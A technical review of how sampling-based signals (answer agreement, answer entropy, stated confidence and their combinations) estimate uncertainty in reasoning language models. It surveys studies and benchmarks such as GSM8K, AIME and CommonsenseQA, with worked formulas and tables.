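# Perturbation-based uncertainty estimates for reasoning models, and why they differ between commonsense and mathematical tasks

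## What sampled reasoning can say about uncertainty

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each partly by chance, so it may give different answers when asked the same question ten times. Perturbation-based uncertainty estimation uses the spread of those answers to measure uncertainty. A user has some reason to rely on an answer if all ten runs reach it, and reason not to if the runs disagree widely. A perturbation is any deliberate change an experimenter makes to the sampling, the prompt, the reasoning text or the numbers inside the model to see whether the answer changes. The mildest perturbation changes only the random draws.

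The approach suits reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought, or chain, before giving the final answer. A confidently worded chain can still end in a mistake, and token probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, but anyone who can run a model twice can compare the results. The comparison is more useful for some models and kinds of question than for others, and most of the evidence comes from small and mid-sized open models.

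Researchers first sampled many reasoning chains to raise accuracy. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method of sampling varied chains and keeping the most common answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, quote figures showing that this vote raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on the school math word problems of GSM8K, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on the everyday-knowledge questions of CommonsenseQA. They add that two benchmark totals cannot show why the gains differ.

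### How two runs come apart

*AdaptThink* (2025) describes the usual layout of a reasoning model's output: a long stretch of thinking, a marker that ends it, and then a short solution with the final answer. The model samples all of it in the same way, token by token. Write $x$ for the question, $Z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$ for the chain and $A$ for the answer. Then

$$p(Z \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(z_k \mid x, z_{<k}), \qquad p(A \mid x) = \sum_{Z} p(Z \mid x)\, p(A \mid Z, x).$$

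In the product, the probability of each token depends on everything before it. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) uses the product in the same form. The sum adds up the probability of an answer over all the chains that could lead to it. There are too many chains to compute that sum, so experimenters sample some and count the answers those chains reach.

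Temperature controls how adventurous the draws are. Before each draw the network assigns every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $\ell_i$, and the sampler turns the scores into probabilities with a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}.$$

If two candidate tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being sampled at temperature $T = 1$, 88% at $T = 0.5$, and 62% at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, that chance approaches 100%, so sampling becomes greedy decoding.

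Sampling one different token can change the answer, because that token becomes part of the context for every later one. If a model solving a word problem writes "6 dollars each" in one run and "6 dollars in all" in another, the two runs go on to solve different equations. Most tokens don't affect the answer this way. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which roughly 20% of the tokens in a chain had high entropy, meaning that several continuations were plausible. Most of those tokens were connectives such as "wait" and "thus". Papamichalis and Ruane point out that the uncertainty at one token mixes the choice of connective with the choice of substance. They construct an example of two positions where the one with the higher token entropy has much less uncertainty about content (0.08 nats, the unit of entropy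 under natural logarithms, against 1.34 at the other). So a high-entropy token need not be a forking point, a place where the choice of the next token sharply changes the distribution of final answers. Counting final answers avoids this problem but requires running the model many times.

Random sampling is only one source of variation in a model's answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's uncertainty to four sources: the input, the parameters, the next-token distributions and the decoding procedure. Repeated sampling keeps the prompt and weights fixed. Rewording the question changes the input, and adding noise inside the network approximates a slight change in the parameters. Each of the three methods can expose an instability that the others miss.

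### Counting the answers

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang et al., 2026) describes the basic procedure, which samples $k$ outputs for the same prompt at a temperature above zero. The paper uses $k = 5$ and $T = 0.7$. A parser that treats 26 and 26.00 as the same number extracts the final answer from each output, and $\hat p(a)$ is the fraction of outputs that end in answer $a$.

Three quantities follow. Answer disagreement is the general name for the extent to which final answers differ across runs. The majority share is the largest $\hat p(a)$, and it doubles as the confidence score that goes with self-consistency. Answer entropy is the Shannon entropy of the whole distribution,

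$$\hat H = -\sum_a \hat p(a) \log \hat p(a),$$

in nats. For a 4–1 split this is $-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 0.50$. Five samples can fall in only seven patterns:

| Split of five answers | Majority share | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.4 | 1.05 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.4 | 1.33 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 0.2 | 1.61 |

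The majority share is the same whether five sampled answers split 3–2 or 3–1–1, while entropy is higher for the 3–1–1 split. Whether this difference is useful has to be tested, because the majority answer may be no more likely to be correct in a 3–2 split than in a 3–1–1 split.

Five samples give only a rough estimate of entropy. If a model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, all five samples will agree 59% of the time. If it is split evenly between two answers, they will still agree one time in sixteen. Zero observed entropy therefore means only that the model's answer is probably fairly stable.

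For free-text answers, an entropy over strings would count "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy, usually with a second model that judges whether two answers imply each other. For numbers and option letters, the grouping reduces to an exact match, so semantic entropy becomes ordinary answer entropy. Arana and colleagues compared the two measures on tasks with such answers and found no reliable difference in how well they predicted errors. Since the measures were nearly the same by construction on those tasks, the result has little bearing on open-ended text.

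### Where in the output the disagreement arises

Two models can disagree with themselves equally often and for quite different reasons. An identity from information theory makes the difference exact:

$$H(A \mid x) = I(A; Z \mid x) + H(A \mid Z, x).$$

The left side is the entropy of the answer given the question, which repeated sampling estimates. $H(A \mid Z, x)$ is the entropy that remains in the answer once the chain is complete, averaged over chains. $I(A; Z \mid x)$ is the mutual information between answer and chain, or how much seeing the chain reduces uncertainty about the model's answer. The identity holds for any model because it rearranges the definition of mutual information.

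Suppose three models each answer "12" half the time and "7" half the time, but differ in how much the answer depends on the reasoning chain. In the settled model, every chain reaches one of the two numbers, and the answer always matches it. In the unsettled model, both answers remain equally likely after any chain. The leaky model is between these two, since each chain favours one number and the answer matches that number nine times in ten.

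| Model | $H(A \mid x)$ | $I(A; Z \mid x)$ | $H(A \mid Z, x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Leaky | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.325 |
| Unsettled | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

What an experiment measures depends on what it holds fixed. All three models give 50/50 over fresh runs from the start, so those runs cannot distinguish them. But when one finished chain is kept and only the answer is sampled ten times, the settled model gives 10–0 and the unsettled model gives about 5–5.

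| What runs again | What stays fixed | What the spread of answers estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chain and the answer | The question | $H(A \mid x)$, both terms together |
| The rest of the chain and the answer | The question and the first $k$ steps | $H(A \mid x, z_{\le k})$ |
| The answer only | The question and one complete chain | $H(A \mid x, z)$ for that chain |

Averaging the answer-only entropy over many chains gives $H(A \mid Z, x)$, and subtracting that from the whole-chain entropy gives the mutual information. When an experimenter keeps part of a chain, the measurement excludes the uncertainty that the kept steps have already resolved. Keeping more of the chain cannot raise the entropy on average over chains, but it can in a particular chain, for example where the model writes "wait" and reconsiders a conclusion that seemed settled.

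*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) suggests that real models resemble the imaginary one whose answer is settled once the chain is written. It tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 200 MathVista problems (mathematics with pictures). The model answered, reasoned further and answered again, with everything earlier left in its context. After a single round, the probability of the answer tokens rose to nearly 1. An earlier answer in the context influences the model more strongly than an ordinary chain does, and the paper presents the single-turn effect as a weaker form of the same effect. Some uncertainty can still remain after the chain. *Know What You Know* (2026) studied two small distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and found that token entropy separated right from wrong outputs better in the answer segment than in the thinking segment. The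 answer segment normally contains a written-out solution as well as the final number, so its entropy is not a clean measure of $H(A \mid Z, x)$.

A related division appears in methods that score single outputs. *PiCSAR* (2025) ranks candidate chains by $\log p(Z \mid x) + \log p(A \mid Z, x)$, which adds confidence in the chain to confidence in the answer given the chain. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) argue in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* that relying on the probability of the whole output ties the answer to one particular way of reaching it. An answer supported by many differently worded chains can lose to an answer with one very probable chain. Summing the probabilities of all chains that reach the same answer removes this dependence on wording, and counting final answers approximates that sum.

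In the identity, $A$ is whatever answer the model ends up writing, correct or not, so a chain can reduce uncertainty about $A$ by making a wrong answer more likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer and a wrong one equal probability, and its next step changes the split to 10% right and 90% wrong. Its answer entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats even though the right answer has lost four fifths of its probability. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) avoids this problem by replacing $A$ with the known correct answer. This can be done on a benchmark, but not by a user who does not know the answer.

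Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that falling entropy does not by itself imply progress towards the right answer. To measure how often the two occur together, they followed each chain in sixteen open models and correlated the answer entropy at successive points with the surprisal of the right answer (minus the logarithm of its probability). A positive correlation means that the right answer tends to become more probable as entropy falls. On GSM8K, the correlation for Llama-3.1-8B was −0.32 as a base model, trained only to predict raw text, and 0.76 after instruction tuning. For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, it was 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on competition algebra. The researchers attribute the failures on algebra to problems beyond the models' capacity, but this explanation fits the small base models better than it fits a model built for reasoning.

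Results from other measurements along the chain are similarly mixed. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) sampled five answer completions after each step of a chain and found that the total drop in entropy from start to finish had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06). *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) regenerated the rest of a chain from many intermediate points and found that the resulting answers had lower entropy on the AIME 2024 competition problems that the models got right. A low level of disagreement and a large fall in disagreement are different signals, so evidence that one is related to correctness does not show that the other is.

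### Ignorance, ambiguity and chance

Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limitations, and better training or access to the missing facts would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or chance in the question, so more training would not remove it.

Disagreement among sampled answers alone does not show whether the model lacks knowledge or the question has several valid answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?" A model that knew the winner in every sport could still split its answers, because the question does not name a sport. When a question asks for the birth year of an obscure official, the same split can come from ignorance. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) draws the same contrast between a model that spreads its answers because it does not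 know the answer and a model that has several valid answers to choose from.

Agreement between sampled answers is no easier to interpret than disagreement. *From Answers to Interpretations* also describes cases where different readings of a question lead to the same answer, which hides real ambiguity, and cases where rewordings with the same meaning produce spurious disagreement. A model may also have learned something false and repeat it in every run. Such a consistent error has zero answer entropy, so more samples will not reveal it. Cai and colleagues compare it to statistical bias, which remains even when repeated measurements average out random error.

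A system that treats all disagreement as likely error will flag ambiguous questions that the model answers acceptably. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) addresses this problem by using a separate signal of ambiguity to adjust the uncertainty score before the system decides what to reject.

A tempting shortcut is to take the entropy identity for the missing separation. Bayesian statistics has a formula of exactly the same shape, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reviews. It treats the model's parameters $\theta$ as uncertain and splits the total into the mutual information between answer and parameters, which counts as epistemic, and the expected entropy given the parameters, which counts as aleatoric:

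$$H(A \mid x) = I(A; \theta \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H(A \mid x, \theta).$$

Here $H(A \mid x)$ is an average over many plausible models. This identity has $\theta$ where the chain identity has $Z$, which changes its meaning. Ordinary repeated sampling uses the same weights $\theta$ in every run, so all the disagreement that one model shows, including the part that its chains explain, falls under the term that the Bayesian formula labels aleatoric. That label fits poorly when a model is guessing at a birth year, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* cites several critics who want new definitions for language models. *Position* (2025) shows that even the established definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. One defines it as disagreement among plausible models, another ties it to how many models remain possible, and another to the distance from familiar data.

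Arana and colleagues hypothesize that inconsistent answers indicate epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies variation across sampling runs as a mixture of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which is the safer interpretation. The epistemic reading is most plausible for well-posed arithmetic problems, because the questions leave little room for ambiguity. Even then, the size of the uncertainty estimate depends on the sampler. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 usually makes the answers more varied, although the model's weights, and therefore what it has learned, stay the same.

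### Testing an uncertainty score

The theory does not specify what disagreement among samples means, so researchers test how well disagreement tracks correctness. They use three standards, and a score can meet one but fail another.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose majority share is the confidence score, and three correct answers score 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6 while two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.4. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The pairs can include answers to different questions, but the within-problem version compares only answers to the same question.

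Calibration compares the score with the observed rate of success. Liu and colleagues define perfect calibration to mean that, among all answers with confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ are correct. If twenty answers each have a majority share of 0.8, sixteen should be right. If only eleven are, the score is overconfident. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Ranking and calibration are independent. Halving every score, for example, leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes a calibrated score badly underconfident.

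In selective prediction, a system answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise abstains or passes the question on. Arana and colleagues tested this on 520 cases, using 130 prompts with each of four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Answering every prompt by majority vote gave 80.6% accuracy. Answering only when all five samples agreed raised accuracy to 90.5% and covered 81% of the cases. When the samples disagreed, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time. However, 40 of the unanimous answers were also wrong, so treating full agreement as a 100% probability of being correct would overstate accuracy by 9.5 points. The set of prompts was small, 30 of them were hand-written formatting tasks, and the models were not told to reason step by step, so the figures are more useful for illustrating the procedure than for predicting how a reasoning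 model would perform.

### The benchmarks

The experiments draw on a small group of public question sets, which differ in subject and also in the form of the answer.

| Benchmark | Subject | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems, about 8,500 in all | Free-form: a number |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Free-form: a number or expression |
| AIME | A harder US high-school competition | Free-form: a whole number from 0 to 999 |
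| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | One of five options |
| StrategyQA | Everyday facts that the solver must combine | Yes or no |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional subjects | One of up to ten options |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | One of four options |

Small differences in how a benchmark is used and scored can change the results. Studies that report on MATH often use only part of it; Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used the algebra problems. A year of AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes accuracy by more than three percentage points. Parsing particularly affects entropy. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues assign a special null answer to any run that is cut off or can't be parsed. This counts as a separate answer, so it can raise the entropy and make a model that only ran out of space look uncertain. The answer format also affects how often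 random guesses agree, which is half the time on a yes-or-no question and one time in a thousand over the full range of AIME answers.

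## Sampling the same question many times

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested repeated sampling on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. They compared agreement among the answers with verbalized confidence (the number a model gives when asked how sure it is), and also tried averaging the two signals.

The models were gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Qwen3-30B-A3B from Alibaba, and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning chains from its much larger R1. Each answered every question ten times and could write up to 60,000 tokens per run. Three of the tasks were mathematical: GSM8K, the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, and the combined AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Eight covered science and related subjects such as economics, and six were grouped as humanities, which included business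 and psychology. None was a commonsense benchmark, so the study can compare mathematics with other academic subjects but not with everyday reasoning.

### Three scores from the same runs

Suppose $K$ runs on one question give answers $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and stated confidences $c_1, \dots, c_K$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\hat a$ be the majority answer, or a random pick among the leaders if there is a tie. The self-consistency score is the majority share:

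$$\mathrm{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a].$$

The verbalized score averages the stated confidence over the runs that gave the majority answer, and ignores the rest:

$$\mathrm{VC} = \frac{1}{|\{i : a_i = \hat a\}|}\sum_{i:\,a_i = \hat a} c_i.$$

The combined score is a weighted sum, with equal weights by default:

$$\mathrm{SCVC} = \lambda\,\mathrm{SC} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{VC}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

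Three invented questions, each with two runs, show what the sum adds:

| Two runs on one question | SC | VC | SCVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, stated confidence 95% and 95% | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Same answer, stated confidence 95% and 70% | 1.0 | 0.825 | 0.913 |
| Different answers, 95% for the one picked | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.725 |

Agreement can't separate the first two questions, and stated confidence can't separate the first from the third. The sum puts all three in order.

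To estimate the AUROC with $K$ samples, Del and colleagues repeatedly drew $K$ of the ten runs for each question, computed the scores, and measured how well the scores ranked correct majority answers above wrong ones. They then averaged over models and tasks. The results below are AUROCs multiplied by 100, so 79.4 means 0.794. The second row is calculated from their per-task figures.

| Domain | VC, K=1 | SC, K=2 | SC, K=8 | VC, K=8 | SCVC, K=2 | SCVC, K=8 |
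|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71.3 | 70.6 | 79.4 | 81.4 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| Mathematics without AIME | 73.7 | 64.7 | 74.2 | 81.2 | 81.6 | 85.6 |
| Science | 73.8 | 66.6 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Humanities | 68.5 | 63.3 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 74.9 | 77.0 |

Self-consistency starts low partly because two runs can only agree or disagree, which gives the score just two values. If $d_w$ is the share of wrong answers on which the two runs disagreed, and $d_c$ the same share for correct answers, then

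$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{d_w - d_c}{2}.$$

The science AUROC of 66.6 therefore means that the two runs disagreed about 33 percentage points more often on wrong answers than on correct ones. Even if two runs never disagreed on a correct answer, they would have to disagree on half of the wrong ones for the AUROC to reach 75. More runs give the score more possible values, and the AUROC rises by 8 to 9 points in every domain between two samples and eight.

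Outside mathematics, averaging stated confidence over more runs helps less, and most of the gain comes by the fifth run. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) explains that this kind of averaging removes variance but not bias. If a model gives the same wrong answer with 95% confidence in every run, the average is still 95%.

Del and colleagues conclude that self-consistency does not overtake stated confidence within eight samples. This holds for the domain averages, but self-consistency scores higher on four of the 17 tasks at $K=8$. The gap is wide on law (66.8 for self-consistency against 59.4) and on AIME (90.0 against 81.7), and under a point on physics and engineering. Law is the more instructive exception because the models got only about half of its questions right, and their stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

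Their main practical advice is to run the model twice and combine the two signals, which they say beats running it eight times and using either signal alone. The combination does win on 14 tasks, though by only 0.2 points on GSM8K, and the better single signal at $K=8$ still wins on law, AIME and GPQA. Even so, coming close to the eight-run result with a quarter of the runs is useful when each run may take tens of thousands of tokens.

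Any mixture of the two signals gave nearly the same AUROC, and performance dropped only when one of them was given no weight. A likely reason is that when most questions get unanimous answers, they tie on agreement, and even a small weight on stated confidence is enough to rank them. Del and colleagues also used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation, to measure how similarly the two scores ranked the questions. The rankings were least alike with few samples and in mathematics, which is also where combining the scores helped most.

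### The apparent advantage of mathematics

Del and colleagues report that the signals improve fastest and combine best in mathematics, and suggest that the models' training on mathematics may be the reason. Much of the apparent advantage comes from AIME, whose 60 problems are about 2% of the mathematical questions but count for a third of the average because each task has equal weight.

On AIME, gpt-oss-20b's majority answer was right 98.2% of the time at $K=8$, which leaves about one error. With one error, AUROC depends only on where that problem ranks, and self-consistency's AUROC for this model had a standard deviation of 13.6 points across redraws. The other two models made roughly 8 and 15 errors, and self-consistency's AUROC for them was 88.0 and 89.7. Disagreement between samples does seem to identify mistakes on AIME, but the evidence comes from about two dozen wrong answers.

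Without AIME, the self-consistency average for mathematics at $K=8$ drops to 74.2, which is below science. Agreement alone therefore shows no general advantage for mathematics in this study. Even without AIME, the combined score is higher for mathematics than for science, at 85.6 against 82.0. Moving from one stated confidence to two combined samples adds 12.9 points in mathematics with AIME but only 7.9 without it, compared with 6.4 in each of the other domains.

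The combined score also differs between the two remaining tasks. At $K=8$ it reaches 88.7 on MMLU-Pro mathematics but 82.4 on GSM8K, which is lower than on engineering, chemistry, business or physics. Qwen3-30B-A3B accounts for part of the low GSM8K score. Its self-consistency score there rose only from 57.0 with two samples to 59.7 with eight, while the other two models reached about 76. Qwen3 was right on more than 95% of the problems, and it apparently made much the same mistake each time it got a problem wrong. Testing only that model would have suggested that agreement between samples is almost useless for estimating uncertainty on grade-school arithmetic.

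The choice of prompt also complicates the comparison. In the main experiment, Del and colleagues prompted the model to treat its answer as fixed and to report its confidence from its own hesitation and doubt. When they compared six ways of obtaining a confidence figure, this one scored 69.4 in mathematics, while a plain request for a number from 1 to 100 scored 73.2. The plain request was one point ahead in science and 1.4 points behind in the humanities. They note that simpler wording helped a good deal on AIME. Some of the combination's gain in mathematics may therefore have come from making up for a prompt that suited mathematics badly.

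In three of the six methods, the model read a finished chain in a second pass and judged it. The best of these reached 73.8 in mathematics, barely above the plain request. Asking the judge to look for hedging language did worst in all three domains. Using the tokens for a second full run, combined with stated confidence, worked better.

The study's error ranges come from redrawing runs on the same questions, so they do not measure how much the AIME result would change with 60 different problems. Part of the apparent precision at $K=8$ comes from reusing runs, since any two draws of eight from the same ten share at least six. For a simple average, this makes the spread less than half of what it would be with eight fresh runs each time. The study also measures only ranking, not calibration.

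### What long reasoning does to the two signals

Ranking stated confidence above agreement across samples reverses an earlier finding about language models. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study by Lyu and colleagues in which agreement across samples was often better calibrated than stated confidence, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

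The reversal probably depends a lot on reasoning length. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort and compared the two at equal token use. On mathematics, physics and psychology, self-consistency was a much weaker uncertainty estimate with long reasoning than with short, while stated confidence remained a strong one.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, kept each model's weights fixed and switched its reasoning mode on and off, over five benchmarks and 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. The effect remained in all nine comparisons that used only the problems each mode got wrong, so it was not just due to reasoning models failing on different problems. If wrong answers match more often, agreement between samples is weaker evidence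 that an answer is right.

Stated confidence, meanwhile, seems to depend on the reasoning. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) controlled how long a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 could reason before it answered. If the model stopped reasoning before its token budget ran out, they appended "Wait" to make it continue, and they cut the reasoning off when the budget ran out. The 270 open-ended questions came from five benchmarks. Slightly under half tested fact retrieval, and nearly all the rest tested mathematics.

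With no reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised it to 0.80, and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% on correct answers but fell to about 80% on wrong ones. On the fact questions, reasoning barely changed accuracy (51% without it and 53% with 200 tokens) but raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, so better answers can't explain the improvement. Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no stored measure of its certainty, and that its stated confidence summarizes the alternatives that came up in the chain. For example, a chain that considers Cambridge, then London, then returns to Cambridge contains some evidence of doubt.

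They also compared this with semantic entropy over ten short answers, sampled without any reasoning, which used about the same number of tokens in total as one 200-token chain:

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact retrieval | Stated confidence after 200 tokens | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Fact retrieval | Semantic entropy of ten short answers | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics | Stated confidence after 200 tokens | 0.56 | 0.73 |
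| Mathematics | Semantic entropy of ten short answers | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Entropy ranks better in both rows, by a wide margin in mathematics. But the two methods were applied to different sets of answers. Without reasoning, the most common mathematical answer was wrong three times in four, and those errors may be easier to detect than the ones that remain after the model has worked through the problem. The result also doesn't show how ten full chains would compare with one, which is the comparison closest to what Del and colleagues studied.

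The argument about stored confidence rests partly on another experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini read DeepSeek's chains and predicted the final answer. The entropy of its predictions served as an uncertainty score. With chains of about 3,400 tokens, this score reached an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. Podolak and Verma take this to mean that almost all of the signal is in the text.

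The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.57, so they ranked questions rather differently, although they performed about equally well. DeepSeek was instructed to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so its chains contained phrases such as "I'm pretty confident" that the reader could find. The prompt used to generate the reader's candidate answers also included an instruction to list the correct answer, so the candidates did not come from the chain alone. The first experiment is better evidence, and it shows that reasoning makes stated confidence more useful in this model, regardless of what the model has stored.

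More reasoning does not always make a model's stated confidence more trustworthy. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied the reasoning effort of two early-2025 commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, and measured calibration. Where more effort raised accuracy, as on GPQA, calibration improved too. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose a little and calibration error rose much more. On StrategyQA, a commonsense benchmark, neither changed much. On questions that a model got wrong at every effort level, more reasoning made it more confident, which raised calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

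These findings are compatible with Podolak and Verma's. Podolak and Verma found the largest improvement between no reasoning and a few hundred tokens, while the lowest setting that Mei and colleagues tested already involved some reasoning. Calibration can also worsen while ranking improves if confidence rises on wrong answers but rises more on right ones. Errors that survive a long chain are dangerous because the runs tend to agree on them and the model's stated confidence tends to be high in each run. Combining agreement with stated confidence doesn't help detect a wrong answer when both are high.

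### Letting confidence choose the answer

Del and colleagues use the combined score to decide which majority answers to trust, and never to change the answer itself. Another approach gives confident runs more say in the vote. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) writes the weighted vote as

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\,\tilde c_i,$$

where $\tilde c_i$ is run $i$'s confidence after normalization across the runs. If every $\tilde c_i$ is equal, this is the ordinary majority vote. If two runs answer 7 with weight 0.2 each and a third answers 12 with weight 0.6, the answer is 12.

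Weighting answers could reduce the number of samples needed. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a hypothetical model whose correct answers get twice the weight of its wrong ones, and which then needs a quarter as many samples to reach 90% accuracy. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* gives a smaller saving in practice, over 40% on average for the same accuracy.

More recent results are less encouraging. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none beat a plain majority vote after correction for multiple comparisons. Weighted and unweighted voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted choice was right in 56.3% of cases. Even if the plain majority was wrong every time the weighted choice was right, weighting could have added at most 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. *From Hidden States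 to Stated Confidence* trained a model to state better confidence figures, and weighting 16 samples raised its accuracy on TriviaQA's trivia questions from 78.59% to 79.05%. Accuracy would have been 87.19% if a correct answer had been chosen whenever any of the 16 samples contained one.

A confidence score can rank questions well but help little in a vote among answers to the same question. Most of the variation in the score may come from some questions being harder than others. That variation helps a system decide when to abstain, but a vote depends only on differences between answers to one question. Althoubi found that one signal even changed direction. With the same weights, a higher log-probability of the answer predicted correctness when reasoning was off and error when it was on.

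### Five samples from commercial models

Arana and colleagues used answer entropy alone, without stated confidence. Their 130 prompts were 50 GSM8K problems, 50 multiple-choice questions from MMLU (an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro) and 30 tasks with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence about the weather without using any digits. The error counts below are calculated from the accuracy they report for each of the four models.

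| Task | Cases | Wrong majority answers | AUROC of answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 12 | 0.680 |
| MMLU | 200 | 59 | 0.656 |
| Constraint-following | 120 | 30 | 0.963 |

The difference between GSM8K and MMLU is too small to interpret because the GSM8K figure depends on 12 errors, none of which came from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The constraint figure is high because of how the study scored those tasks. The parser extracted a number for GSM8K and a letter for MMLU, but for a constraint task it recorded only whether the output passed a rule-based check. Two different sentences therefore counted as the same answer if both passed. The entropy measured how evenly the five outputs split between passing and failing, and the same check decided whether the majority answer was correct. A high AUROC then means that the models seldom failed a constraint all five times. Someone who has the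 checker doesn't need the uncertainty score, because running the check on a single output shows whether it meets the constraint.

Exact-match grouping also explains why semantic entropy did no better than answer entropy on these tasks. Arana and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the two measures functionally equivalent. The two measures' AUROCs matched for both Claude models, and for GPT-4o they were 0.643 and 0.609, with bootstrap intervals identical to three decimal places. A fair test of grouping by meaning would need free-text answers and a model to judge which are equivalent.

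Their selective prediction results are more informative because they show how quickly reliability falls once the samples disagree. Accepting 4–1 splits as well as unanimous answers raised coverage from 81.0% to 94.2% and lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 84.2%. That implies about 69 cases with a 4–1 split. Although 80% of the samples agreed in these cases, the majority answer was wrong in a little over half of them. The constraint tasks contributed to this, and the numbers are small.

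Arana and colleagues also had the model answer again with step-by-step reasoning whenever its five samples disagreed. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%, the result expected if reasoning corrected all 61 errors where the samples had disagreed and none of the 40 where they had been unanimous. Reasoning on every prompt gave 100% accuracy for about 29% more tokens, so reasoning also fixed the consistent errors when it was applied to them. A perfect score is surprising, given that GPT-4o-mini had started at 60% on the set's MMLU questions. Because the baseline used no step-by-step reasoning, the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of choosing where to apply it.

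### Returns to more samples

Five or ten samples are enough to show that a model's answers vary, but they underestimate the variation. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, notes that work on language models typically uses about ten samples and that the usual estimate of semantic entropy is too low. This is mainly because rare answers missing from the sample are counted as having zero probability.

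*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives a simple model in which the $r$-th most common of $S$ possible answers has probability proportional to $1/r$. With five possible answers, the rarest has a probability of about 8.8%. It appears 0.88 times on average in ten samples, and there is a 40% chance that it doesn't appear at all.

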